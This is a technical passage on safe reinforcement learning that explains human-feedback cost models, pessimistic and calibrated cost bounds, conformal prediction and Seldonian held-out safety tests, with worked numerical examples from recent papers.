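In the only test with a human reviewer, one person watched a simulated HalfCheetah and labelled an episode as a violation if the robot fell within 150 steps. Each method had three training runs, each with 100 labelled episodes and no other reward. The reviewer then judged ten new episodes per run without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 67% of episodes with TraCeS, 50% with RLSF and 33% with the simpler method. With only 30 episodes per method, the gap between TraCeS and RLSF is five episodes and could easily be due to chance. With all three methods, the robot fell far more often than a target of staying upright in 90% of episodes would allow.

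### Violations that can be undone

The ratios in TraCeS never exceed 1, so the estimated probability of no violation can never rise as an episode continues. This fits irreversible violations, such as a crash or a running total of cost that has passed its budget.

The model does not fit cases where reviewers forgive a problem that the system later fixes. Suppose a software agent deletes a file at step 50 and always restores it by step 100. Reviewers label the episode unacceptable at the first checkpoint and acceptable at the second. The model can't represent a rise in the probability of acceptance from 0 to 1, so its best fit is 0.5 at both checkpoints. This gives a total cost of 0.69, more than six times the budget, even though every reviewer accepts the final result. The designer could ask reviewers to judge only finished episodes, but this would make credit assignment harder. The instructions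 could instead define any deletion as a violation, even if the agent later restores the file.

### Labels that arrive after the policy has changed

A label on an old episode remains valid for that episode, but the current policy may produce such episodes more or less often than the old one did. Suppose the old policy took a shortcut in 2% of episodes, the new one takes it in 40%, and a quarter of shortcuts end in a violation. If nothing else causes violations, the violation rate has risen from 0.5% to 10%, but an estimate from the old labels would still be 0.5%.

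If the designer knows how often each policy takes the shortcut, weighting the old episodes can correct the estimate. Each old shortcut episode counts 20 times, and each other episode counts about 0.6 times. But 1,000 old episodes contain only about 20 shortcuts and five violations, so the corrected estimate is imprecise. If the old policy never took the shortcut, weighting cannot correct the estimate at all. The errors also tend to understate the cost, because training favours behaviour whose learned cost is too low.

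RLSF and TraCeS therefore alternate between improving the policy and collecting fresh labels. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) measured the benefit of fresh labels for their method, PbCRL, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. With a cost model trained only on earlier data, the policy's mean cost was 22.7 against a limit of 20 in one navigation task and 37.5 against a limit of 35 in another. With a few new labels during training, the mean costs were 18.5 and 34.9, both within the limits.

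Some harms also take time to surface. If only 40% of harms are reported within a week, a week-old batch with a reported harm rate of 0.4% has a true rate of about 1%. A designer who labels every unreported case as safe would train the cost model to rate the slowest harms as acceptable.

### Choosing which episodes to label

When reviewers can label only a small share of episodes, the choice of episodes affects what the cost model learns. RLSF sends an episode to the evaluator if it contains enough states unlike any the evaluator has already seen, so it sends fewer as the policy stabilizes. In tests by Chirra and colleagues, this rule did better with about 1,950 requests than random selection or selection by model uncertainty did with 2,000.

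TraCeS selects the episodes whose predicted total cost is most uncertain relative to its size for human labelling. With 1,000 labelled episodes per run, this kept the mean cost within budget on all 12 tasks, whereas random selection exceeded the budget on Hopper (31.1) and BallRun (30.8). On the other ten tasks, neither method was consistently safer. Because the uncertainty comes from the cost estimator itself, an episode with a wrong estimate but low uncertainty may never reach a reviewer.

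A random sample of the remaining episodes guards against that and lets the designer estimate the violation rate. Suppose reviewers label all 500 uncertain episodes out of 10,000 and find 60 violations, then label a random 1% of the rest and find one violation in 95. The raw rate among labelled episodes is 10.3%, which reflects how the designer chose them. Since each randomly chosen episode represents 100, the estimated total is 60 + 100 = 160 violations, or 1.6%. Most of that estimate comes from a single label, so a larger random sample would be worthwhile.

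### Inferring the cost from examples of bad behaviour

Sometimes the only labels are a few recordings of what the system should avoid, such as videos of drivers running red lights. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns a cost from 50 such "non-preferred" trajectories and a larger, unlabelled set of successful trajectories, only some of which are safe. The system never interacts with its environment during training.

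The method repeatedly pairs a non-preferred trajectory with one from the mixed set and trains the cost model to give the first a higher total cost. This ordering is wrong for some pairs, because the mixed set also contains dangerous trajectories. Burnwal and colleagues argue that the comparison is right on average, which is usually enough. A second loss term encourages the model to represent nearby steps in the same trajectory similarly. The policy then learns to imitate the mixed set while avoiding actions with a high predicted future cost.

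On six simulated tasks, OSIL learned policies about as safe as those of a method with access to the true costs and rewards. On the paper's normalised cost measure, it outperformed the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8. The learned cost followed the true cost closely on three tasks and only partly on the others, including a swimming task in which the two sets differed little, with mean costs of 155 and 110.

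In one navigation task, performance declined as the number of non-preferred trajectories fell from 50 to five and as the share of mislabelled ones rose to 50%. The examples must also cover the kinds of behaviour to avoid. When Burnwal and colleagues mixed failed, low-reward trajectories into the non-preferred set, dangerous behaviour was underrepresented and none of the methods learned a safe policy.

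### The missing zero in pairwise comparisons

OSIL learns only that some trajectories are worse than others, and it weighs cost against imitation without enforcing a budget. A limit requires more. The usual model for comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, states that

P(A is judged more harmful than B) = 1/(1 + exp(C_B − C_A)),

where C_A and C_B are the costs of A and B. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to every cost leaves every prediction unchanged. Three responses with costs of −3, −1 and 2 fit the comparisons exactly as well as the same responses with costs of 2, 4 and 7, or −8, −6 and −3. If a positive cost counts as a violation, the number of violations is one in the first case, three in the second and none in the third. When reviewers compare only answers to the same question, the added number can even differ from one question to the next.

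A designer can fix the cost scale by convention. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that weighs language models' errors by their consequences, sets the median cost at 2. This convention works for comparing errors, but the median can't serve as a safety limit because half of all cases lie above it, however safe they are.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, obtain a meaningful zero by asking for a second kind of label. Crowdworkers first mark each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then say which of two responses is more harmful. For a pair in which W is the more harmful response and L the less harmful, the loss is

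−ln σ(C_W − C_L) − ln σ(s_W C_W) − ln σ(s_L C_L),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the sign s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term contains only a difference. The other two are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. They amount to comparing each response with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary, whose cost is zero. Adding 25 to every cost would now give safe responses large positive costs and a very high loss. The method's training objective can then use zero as its limit.

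The zero-cost threshold between safe and unsafe is only as reliable as the human labels. Crowdworkers' agreement on safety was 66.5%, and the cost models' safe-or-unsafe classifications matched the labels in 85% to 96% of test cases over three rounds of training.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the comparisons can outweigh the safety labels, since six responses to one prompt yield 15 comparisons but only six labels. In one of its examples, the Safe RLHF cost model assigned a positive cost of 0.80 to a safe response. The count overstates the problem, because the loss above includes two label terms for every comparison. The two kinds of label also don't inherently conflict, since two safe responses can have different negative costs, such as −1 and −3, but a real network may still fail to fit both. The paper proposes training the cost model on safety labels alone. However, when Dai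 and colleagues used a safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with the combined loss.

By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains its cost model only on comparisons, yet treats every response with a cost above zero as harmful. The pairwise loss does not set the boundary between harmful and harmless responses at zero, so a guarantee that the policy meets the cost limit may not apply to actual harm.

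Even when the zero point is correct, comparisons and safety labels do not determine the average cost. Suppose four episodes have true costs of 10, 20, 30 and 400, and a cost model assigns them 10, 20, 30 and 40. With a budget of 25, the model ranks the episodes correctly and labels each one correctly as safe or unsafe. But its predicted mean is 25, which satisfies an expected-cost limit at that budget, while the true mean is 115.

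Li and colleagues found such underestimates when they adapted the Safe RLHF cost model to simulated robots. The resulting policies exceeded the limit on mean cost in five of six tasks. In one of those five, the cost was 27.0 against a limit of 20. PbCRL instead trains the model to give unsafe episodes costs above a positive margin, which stretches the upper tail. It met the limit on all six tasks and reduced the cost in that example to 18.5.

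In the two tasks where Li and colleagues varied the margin, 0.1 was too small, 1 worked well and 2 made the policy too cautious. PbCRL adjusts the margin during training until the predicted share of violations matches the share in fresh labels. This checks how often the policy exceeds its budget, but "safe" or "unsafe" labels don't record how severe a violation is. A limit on mean cost or CVaR depends on that severity.

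## Pessimistic estimates of an uncertain cost

Training is more likely to select a policy if the cost model underestimates its cost, because the policy is then more likely to appear to meet the limit. The model's errors can therefore cause harm even if they average zero over all policies. The usual remedy is a pessimistic cost estimate.

### How selection favours underestimates

Suppose ten policies each have a true expected cost of 26, just over the budget of 25. A designer estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Each estimate has a 31% chance of falling below 25, so the chance that at least one of the ten policies looks safe is 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or about 97%. The lowest of the ten estimates averages 22.9. With 1,000 such policies, the lowest estimate would average 19.5, although each policy's true expected cost would still be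 26.

Selection also makes the cost estimate too low when the designer isn't looking for the lowest cost. If the designer picks the policy with the highest reward among those that look safe, and reward is unrelated to the errors, the chosen policy's estimate averages 23.7. That is 2.3 points too low on average, even though each estimate was unbiased before the choice.

A cost critic can repeat this selection thousands of times in a single training run. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, start with algorithms that update the critic using the lowest predicted cost among the next actions. If Q is the true future cost and ε is random error with a mean of zero, then

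E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q,

where the minimum is over the possible actions. The critic then uses this low figure to update its prediction for the preceding state, so the error spreads backwards through the episode. Other algorithms take no explicit minimum, but when the policy is over its limit they shift it towards actions with a low predicted cost, which has a similar effect.

For CPO and a multiplier method, Gao and colleagues compared the critics' predictions with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The predictions were consistently too low.

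### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound is a value that the true cost exceeds only with a small, stated probability. In the example with ten policies, adding 1.64 standard deviations, or 3.3 points, to an estimate gives a bound that fails 5% of the time. But if all ten policies were just over budget, at least one would pass with 40% probability. To keep the overall error probability η at 5%, the designer can use the union bound and allow each policy an error probability of 0.5%, which requires adding 2.58 standard deviations, or 5.2 points. If all ten policies had a true cost of 26, this would reduce the chance that any passes from 97% with no margin to 1%. However, a policy with a true cost of 22 would pass only 14% of the time.

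This calculation assumes that the errors are normal and that the designer knows their size. Hoeffding's inequality needs neither assumption. If every episode costs between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − η the true mean is at most

sample mean + M√(ln(1/η)/(2n)),

where n is the number of episodes. The margin depends on the largest possible cost, even if costs hardly vary. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, uses the sample variance V as well:

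sample mean + √(2V ln(2/η)/n) + 7M ln(2/η)/(3(n − 1)).

The table shows how much each bound adds to the sample mean when costs lie between 0 and 100 and η is 1%.

| Episodes | Hoeffding | Bernstein, standard deviation 5 | Bernstein, standard deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.5 | 27.5 | 39.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

With plenty of data and steady costs, Bernstein's margin is much smaller. With 50 episodes its last term dominates, and Hoeffding's bound is better.

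Both inequalities are proven, but the proofs assume that the episodes are independent and come from one fixed policy in an unchanging environment, that the maximum cost is known, and that costs are recorded correctly.

To compare m policies, the designer replaces η with η/m. With 1,000 episodes per policy, Hoeffding's margin rises from 4.8 points for one policy to 5.9 for ten and 9.6 for a million. The margin grows slowly with m, but running 1,000 episodes for each of a million policies is impractical. Algorithms with guarantees therefore usually bound the cost and the consequences of each action in each state. These bounds cover every policy at once.

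Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, define the pessimistic cost of an action as

average observed cost + R + U.

R is a Hoeffding margin that shrinks as the system tries the action more often. U allows for uncertainty about where the action leads, and it is needed even when the designer knows every state's cost exactly. Suppose a state has a cost of 100 and the designer estimates that the action leads there 1% of the time. If the true figure is 5%, that state adds 5 to the action's expected cost, not 1. Yu and colleagues bound these transition probabilities with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives narrower margins for rare transitions.

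### Disagreement among networks

A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so visit counts can't measure its uncertainty well. The common substitute is an ensemble of networks, such as ORAC's set of cost critics. The pessimistic estimate is their mean prediction plus k standard deviations. If five cost critics predict 18, 20, 21, 23 and 28 for an action, the mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 3.8. With k = 1 the estimate is 25.8, which exceeds a budget of 25 even though the mean is within it.

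This formula resembles a confidence bound but gives no guarantee by itself. The networks learn from the same data and can all make the same mistake. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) acknowledge this weakness in their algorithm, COX-Q, whose critics receive highly correlated updates and so may agree too closely about unfamiliar situations. The next section discusses whether the networks' spread is a trustworthy measure of probability.

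A simpler version trains two critics and uses the higher of their cost predictions. In the example with ten policies, two independent estimates per policy would lower the chance that at least one looks safe from 97% to 63%. Correlated errors would reduce the benefit. Gao and colleagues tried this on two navigation tasks and found that it reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the networks.

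Networks that predict the environment's next state can disagree too. Let σ(s, a) be the spread of their predictions after action a in state s. A pessimistic cost for that step is then

c(s, a) + κ‖σ(s, a)‖,

where κ is a weight and ‖σ(s, a)‖ combines the spread over all the state's variables into one number. Adding up these costs along simulated episodes gives a high estimate for the whole policy. The exact alternative is to search all plausible models of the environment for the one in which the policy costs most, which is intractable for neural networks. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, proved that with a large enough κ, the penalised cost is at least as high as this worst case. Their proof assumes that the true environment lies within the models' stated margins of error. If the cost function is also learned, the designer adds a multiple of its own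 uncertainty to each step.

### Raising the cost near known hazards

Gao and colleagues' own method, MICE, raises the critic's cost estimates near states where the policy has already incurred cost. It stores the unsafe states from the latest round of training and compares each new state with the ten most similar stored states. The closer the match, the more it adds to the cost of that step. The weight on this extra cost rises when the critic's predictions are below the observed costs and falls when they are above. The weight also shrinks towards zero over training.

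An upper confidence bound raises the cost estimate most where data are scarce, whereas MICE raises it most near dangers already recorded in the data. MICE can therefore correct an underestimate near a familiar hazard, but it does not raise the estimate for a hazard that the policy has never encountered.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated robot tasks with a budget of 25, training each method six times for ten million steps. MICE had fewer violations than the four main baselines and similar or better reward, and its critic's average error was close to zero. They also replaced the memory with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 added to the cost estimate. All three constants reduced reward, and 5 produced more violations than 3. One likely reason is that a constant raises the predicted cost of every action equally, so it does not help the policy separate dangerous actions from safe ones.

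The MICE theorem on the worst violation after an update gives little reassurance in practice. With the settings used in the experiments, it allows the new policy to exceed its budget by about 1,400 times a measure of how much the new actions change predicted cost, minus the extra cost that MICE adds. If that measure is only 0.1, the first term is 140 points, over five times the budget.

On five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, COX-Q trained the policy on a cautious estimate of the tail of the cost. Its critics still underestimated the cost early in training, and the policy exceeded the limit both while collecting data and in tests. The error later approached zero and the costs fell below the limit. Li, Kooij and Spaan conclude that when few steps carry a cost, underestimation is a bigger obstacle than the choice of exploration method.

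Besides estimating cost conservatively, COX-Q explores optimistically while collecting data, as ORAC does. But it avoids actions that would push the mean predicted cost over budget, and if the policy is already over budget, it avoids changes that would raise the cost further. The table compares COX-Q with ORAC's exploration rule on the same critics and with CAL, an earlier method that also uses conservative cost estimates. Each method had one training run and 2,000 test episodes in a driving simulator. The training columns count collisions and departures from the road.

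| Scenario | Test collisions, CAL | Test collisions, ORAC rule | Test collisions, COX-Q | Training events, CAL | Training events, ORAC rule | Training events, COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 | 97 | 99 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | 23 | 18 | 12 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 36 | 28 | 21 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

Limiting the optimism reduced unsafe events in training by 48% to 69% compared with the ORAC rule, although CAL had the fewest in every scenario. The differences in test collisions between COX-Q and the ORAC rule could be due to chance. But in overtaking, the ORAC rule also ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 tests, while COX-Q never did. Neither method came close to meeting the nominal cost limit of 0.01. Each collision adds 10 points to the cost, so COX-Q's 99 collisions alone add about 0.5 points per episode.

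### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Caution can keep a system from discovering safe behaviour, as it sometimes did for WCSAC in the maze. Algorithms that must stay within budget while they learn therefore often combine a pessimistic estimate of cost with an optimistic estimate of reward. The high reward estimate steers the system towards actions it has little data on, and the high cost estimate determines when it may try them. As data accumulate, both estimates approach the true values.

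Before any data are collected, if an episode has 1,000 steps that each cost at most 1, the only certain upper bound on an untested policy's total cost is 1,000, so no untested policy can be guaranteed to meet a budget of 25. The designer therefore usually has to supply a policy already known to be safe.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how a system can learn from that starting point. Their algorithm, CSTRL, handles tasks with several rewards. Before each episode it computes a promising candidate policy and an upper bound B on its expected cost. If B exceeds the budget d, a weighted coin toss decides whether to run the candidate or the known safe policy, whose cost is c₀. The probability of running the candidate is

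(d − c₀)/(B − c₀).

With d = 25, c₀ = 5 and B = 1,000, the candidate runs in about 2% of episodes, and the average cost is at most 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 ≈ 25. The candidate runs half the time once data have reduced B to 45, and always runs once B is 25 or less.

The numerator, d − c₀, is the slack between the safe policy's cost and the budget, and the system learns more slowly when there is less of it. If the safe policy's cost were 23 instead of 5, the candidate would run in only 0.2% of episodes at first, and in 9% when B was 45.

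CSTRL guarantees that, with high probability, no policy it runs has an expected cost above the budget. But the coin toss counts as part of the policy, so in the episodes when the candidate runs, the expected cost could be as high as B.

If the designer knows a safe policy but not its cost, CSTRL can first run that policy until it has collected enough data to establish sufficient slack. This preserves the guarantee but can take a long time. With 1,000-step episodes, a slack of 20, a planned million episodes and an error probability of 1%, the stopping rule needs about 220,000 episodes. If the designer knows no safe policy, some violations may occur while the algorithm looks for one, but their total has a bound that does not grow with further training.

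### How slack affects the amount of data

Regret is the total reward that a system loses during learning compared with always using the best safe policy. For K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, Yu and colleagues proved in 2024 that their algorithm's regret grows no faster than

H²S√(HAK)/(d − c₀),

apart from logarithmic factors, while every policy stays within the expected-cost limit with high probability. This improved on a 2022 algorithm, DOPE, by a factor of √H. Halving the slack doubles the bound, so the system needs four times as many episodes to reach the same average loss.

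The result describes how regret scales but does not provide a usable safety margin. With ten states, ten steps, five actions, a million episodes and an error setting of 0.01, the term U in the pessimistic cost would exceed 60,000 per step throughout training, although no real step costs more than 1. No new policy could then meet the pessimistic limit.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compare the data needed with and without a tolerance for small violations. To find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and whose expected cost exceeds the budget by at most ε, their algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, no more than an unconstrained problem requires. If the final policy's expected cost must not exceed the budget at all, the algorithm needs about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the slack of the safest policy. This is H²/ζ²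 times as many, or 2,500 times as many when H is 1,000 steps and ζ is 20.

Liu and colleagues achieve this by underestimating cost during learning, which encourages exploration, and lowering the budget to compensate. Their guarantee of no violations therefore covers only the policy the algorithm returns, whereas CSTRL's covers every policy it runs. CSTRL's bound on lost performance is also more sensitive to the slack, d − c₀, because it grows with the slack's inverse square. When that term dominates, halving the slack requires 16 times as many episodes for the same bound. These are all upper bounds for problems with finitely many states, and actual performance may be better.

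### SOOPER: returning to a safe policy in time

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, applies the same ideas to robots with continuous states. It too starts from a safe policy, which the designer can train in a simulator or on recorded data. But SOOPER can switch to that policy in the middle of an episode. Before each action, it checks whether

cost so far + pessimistic future cost < d.

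The second term is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the proposed action now and following the safe policy afterwards. It includes a penalty for disagreement among the learned models. Both terms discount later costs. Suppose the budget is 25 and the system has already incurred a cost of 12. If the pessimistic future cost is 10, the total is 22 and the action goes ahead. If it is 15, the total is 27 and the safe policy acts instead. The system therefore keeps enough of its budget in reserve to finish the episode safely.

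Between real episodes, SOOPER trains its policy in the learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the check fails, and the policy receives a low estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned from that point. So the policy learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can earn more by staying away from the limit. It also receives extra reward where the models disagree, so the uncertainty that raises the cost estimate also encourages exploration.

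Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within budget in every episode of training. They assumed random disturbances of a known form, an environment that changes smoothly with known limits, models with reliable margins of error, and a starting policy that is safe in every plausible version of the environment. They also proved that average regret falls towards zero if the environment isn't too complex to learn from a moderate amount of data.

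The penalty weight the proof requires can be very large. With a discount of 1% per step and nine state variables, disagreement equal to 1% of the environment's random noise can add about 4 to the estimated cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. A designer will usually need a smaller weight, which the theorem does not cover.

Wendl and colleagues tested different values of the weight in one task, in which a cart had to swing up a pole without leaving a permitted range. Higher values kept the cost within its limit more consistently and reduced the reward only slightly. This fits the theory, but one task is weak evidence for how to choose the weight in others.

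In the main experiments, the researchers trained safe policies in simulators with altered physics and then continued training with the correct physics, using five runs per task. SOOPER's average cost stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks, and its reward matched or exceeded that of every baseline that also stayed within budget. SOOPER remained safe when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's actions, up to a quarter of the maximum action size, even though these disturbances violated the proof's assumptions about noise.

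They also trained SOOPER directly on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so harder collisions counted more. Over five runs, average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and the final reward was roughly twice that of the starting policy. A second set of runs started from a policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving and also improved without breaking the limit.

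Both the theorem and the experiments concern average cost. Wendl and colleagues do not address limits on the probability of entering particular states, which they leave to future work.

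## Calibrating the uncertainty behind a bound

A designer who adds a safety margin to a cost estimate usually states an error rate, such as a 5% chance that the true cost exceeds the estimate plus the margin. If the real rate is 21%, the margin protects much less than it appears to. Calibration means comparing stated error rates with observed ones and correcting any difference.

Ensembles often need this correction, because networks with the same data and architecture share some mistakes. Suppose five networks each predict a policy's cost with a standard error of 4 points, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. The shared error moves all five predictions together, so it does not add to their spread, which is typically about 1.8 points. The error of their mean has a standard deviation of 3.7 points. A designer who adds 1.64 times the spread, or 2.9 points, expects the bound to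 fail 5% of the time, but if the errors are normal, it fails about 21% of the time. Adding more networks would not bring the rate below 20%.

### Counting violations

The most direct remedy ignores the cost model and counts violations. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, takes three steps:

1. Fix the policy and choose η, the error probability of the guarantee.
2. Run n new, independent episodes under the conditions of deployment and count the violations, k.
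3. Find the violation rate p at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability exactly η. This p is the upper bound.

With no violations, the probability in step 3 is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 episodes without a violation give an upper bound of 1% with 95% confidence. Three violations in 300 would give 2.6%. Hoeffding's inequality would give 7.1% even with no violations, because it also covers outcomes that vary much more.

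As in the earlier test with 90 clean episodes, this guarantee holds with high probability for the policy being tested. The share of approved policies that are safe can still be far below 95%. Suppose that out of 1,000 candidates, ten never violate their budget and 990 violate it in 1.5% of episodes. All ten safe policies pass, but so do about 11 of the others, so roughly half of the approved policies exceed the 1% limit.

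### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calibrates the predictions of any model, including a cost model. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, use a one-sided version to bound how well patients would have done under a standard treatment they did not receive. For the cost of an episode, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the cost model on one part of the data.
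2. For n other episodes, subtract the predicted cost from the actual cost.
3. Sort these errors from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that error to the prediction for a new episode.

With 99 calibration episodes, step 3 picks the 95th smallest error. If it is 8 points, a predicted cost of 14 gets an upper bound of 22. The method assumes the new episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds however wrong the cost model is, although a bad model produces a wide margin.

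The 95% coverage is an average over calibration sets, so the bound from a particular set can cover less. With 99 episodes, there is a 2.5% chance that the resulting bound fails in more than a tenth of new episodes. With 19 episodes, that chance is 13.5%. A designer who needs a guarantee for a particular calibration set can use the largest of 59 errors. This covers at least 95% of new episodes with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

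The 95% is also an average over situations. If a tenth of episodes take place at night, a bound that fails in half of those and never during the day still holds in 95% of episodes.

A conformal calculation can improve training without guaranteeing anything. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) starts with an ensemble that predicts future reward. It measures how badly the ensemble's estimates fit held-out steps, takes a conformal quantile of those errors, and divides the ensemble's spread by that quantile. Learning is more cautious where the ratio is high. The quantile bounds the error on a fresh step from the same data, but the spread is a different quantity, so the ratio has no guaranteed error rate. Upadhyay therefore describes the quantile as a scale factor, not a guarantee for each state.

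UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine simulated locomotion tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it extends. In a single-run test on four tasks, removing the conformal scaling reduced the average from 59.4 to 45.2. Both tests measured reward on tasks with no safety cost, so they show that the scaling is useful but not that any stated coverage holds.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) uses the same idea to choose a setting, such as the threshold of a filter that blocks responses with high predicted harm. Let the loss be 1 if a harmful response gets through and 0 otherwise. With 199 labelled responses and a limit of 5%, the designer counts the harmful responses that each threshold lets through, adds one for the unseen next case, and divides by 200. The designer then picks the most permissive threshold with a result of at most 5%, which here lets nine through. The probability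 that the next response is harmful and gets through is then at most 5%, again averaged over calibration sets.

This works because tightening the filter never lets more harmful responses through. The same paper proves that if the loss can both rise and fall as the setting changes, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. This happens because, with enough unrelated settings to choose from, one will look safe by luck.

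Two later papers give guarantees for non-monotone losses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that with m settings and n calibration cases, the excess over the limit is of order √(log m / n), so a large enough sample makes it small. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the method is valid whenever the choice of setting is stable, which roughly means that no single calibration case affects it much.

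### A held-out safety test

The approach of Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, makes refusal part of the algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if the probability that it returns a solution that breaks the user's limit is at most a chosen number. Their number corresponds to η, and they distinguish it carefully from the probability in a chance constraint. A typical Seldonian algorithm has three steps:

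1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose the candidate that performs best among those expected to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's undesired behaviour. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the second part consists of 1,000 episodes run with the candidate, costs lie between 0 and 100, the budget is 25 and η is 1%. Hoeffding's margin is then 4.8 points. A candidate with a mean cost of 19 has an upper bound of 23.8 and passes. One with a mean of 21 has a bound of 25.8, so the algorithm returns no solution, even though the candidate may well be within budget.

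Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often returned treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which by the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below about 1.5%. It could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

An algorithm that always refuses also satisfies the definition, so the guarantee does not ensure usefulness. Refusal also requires a fallback, such as the existing treatment. Where data are scarce, Thomas and colleagues allow approximate bounds, such as those from Student's t-test, which are tighter but can fail more often than stated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the same split and test to language models.

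The split protects the guarantee only if the second part stays unseen. Suppose a policy violates its budget in 2% of episodes, each time because of a different rare situation. A test on 300 scenarios reveals about six violations. The designer retrains the policy until it handles those six, then reruns the same 300 scenarios and finds no violations. The 3/n rule now gives an upper bound of 1%, but the true rate is still nearly 2%, so a fresh set of 300 scenarios would again reveal about six violations.

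### When the new policy changes the data

Calibration data usually come from an old policy, and a new policy may fail in different places. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with a drone. A person watches the robot and stops any run that looks unsafe, and the system records the state in which the run ended. It later raises an alarm in states that are more like the recorded failures than like safe states. A conformal quantile sets the alarm's threshold, and a special proof allows the same failures to be used both to build the alarm and to calibrate it.

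With 25 recorded failures and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the alarm misses at most 10% of unsafe runs on average. In a test with camera images, one person stopped 45 of 200 simulated flights because they seemed likely to miss a gate. The average miss rate stayed below the permitted rate for every image representation Feldman and colleagues tried.

That guarantee holds only while the original policy is flying the drone. In another simulation, the original policy hit an obstacle in 52% of runs. Changing the policy to keep the drone out of the flagged region lowered the collision rate to 32% in 50 test runs. The rate would have fallen to about 5% if the region had still contained 90% of failures. A policy that never enters the flagged region can fail only outside it, and the drone now tended to hit the corners of obstacles.

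A second version followed the original policy until the drone's planned path entered the flagged region, then steered towards a recorded safe flight. Collisions fell to 14%. The drone visits the same states as before until the alarm goes off, so the alarm remains calibrated, but no theorem covers what the backup controller does afterwards.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, correct for the change of policy itself. They assume that the designer has a policy π₀ that already meets the limit, along with records of its actions and violations. A new policy π has been optimised for reward. Their method limits how much more often the system may take any action than π₀ would:

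π_β(a | x) is proportional to min(π(a | x), β π₀(a | x)).

Here x is the situation, a is an action and β is the cap. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the optimised policy.

Suppose the safe policy π₀ chooses three actions with probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, while π chooses them with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. With β = 2, the capped values are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.02, which rescale to about 24%, 71% and 5%. The third action, which π₀ rarely takes, drops from 60% to about 5%.

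Because the designer knows both sets of probabilities, they can use the old records to estimate how risky each capped policy would be. If π₀ took 1,000 recorded actions, about ten were of the third kind. Suppose five of these caused violations and no other action did. With β = 2, each of the ten counts 4.8 times. Adding one imaginary violation with the largest weight, to account for the unseen next case, gives an estimated risk of 2.8%. With β = 2.5, the estimate is 3.5%. Under a 3% limit, the method would accept β = 2 and reject β = 2.5.

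The search starts with the smallest β and stops at the first one that fails, even if a larger value looks safe. The theorem still allows the expected loss to exceed the limit by an amount that depends on how much β would change if one calibration case were replaced. With a limit of 20% and losses between 0 and 1, an average relative change of 5% would raise the guaranteed bound to 24%.

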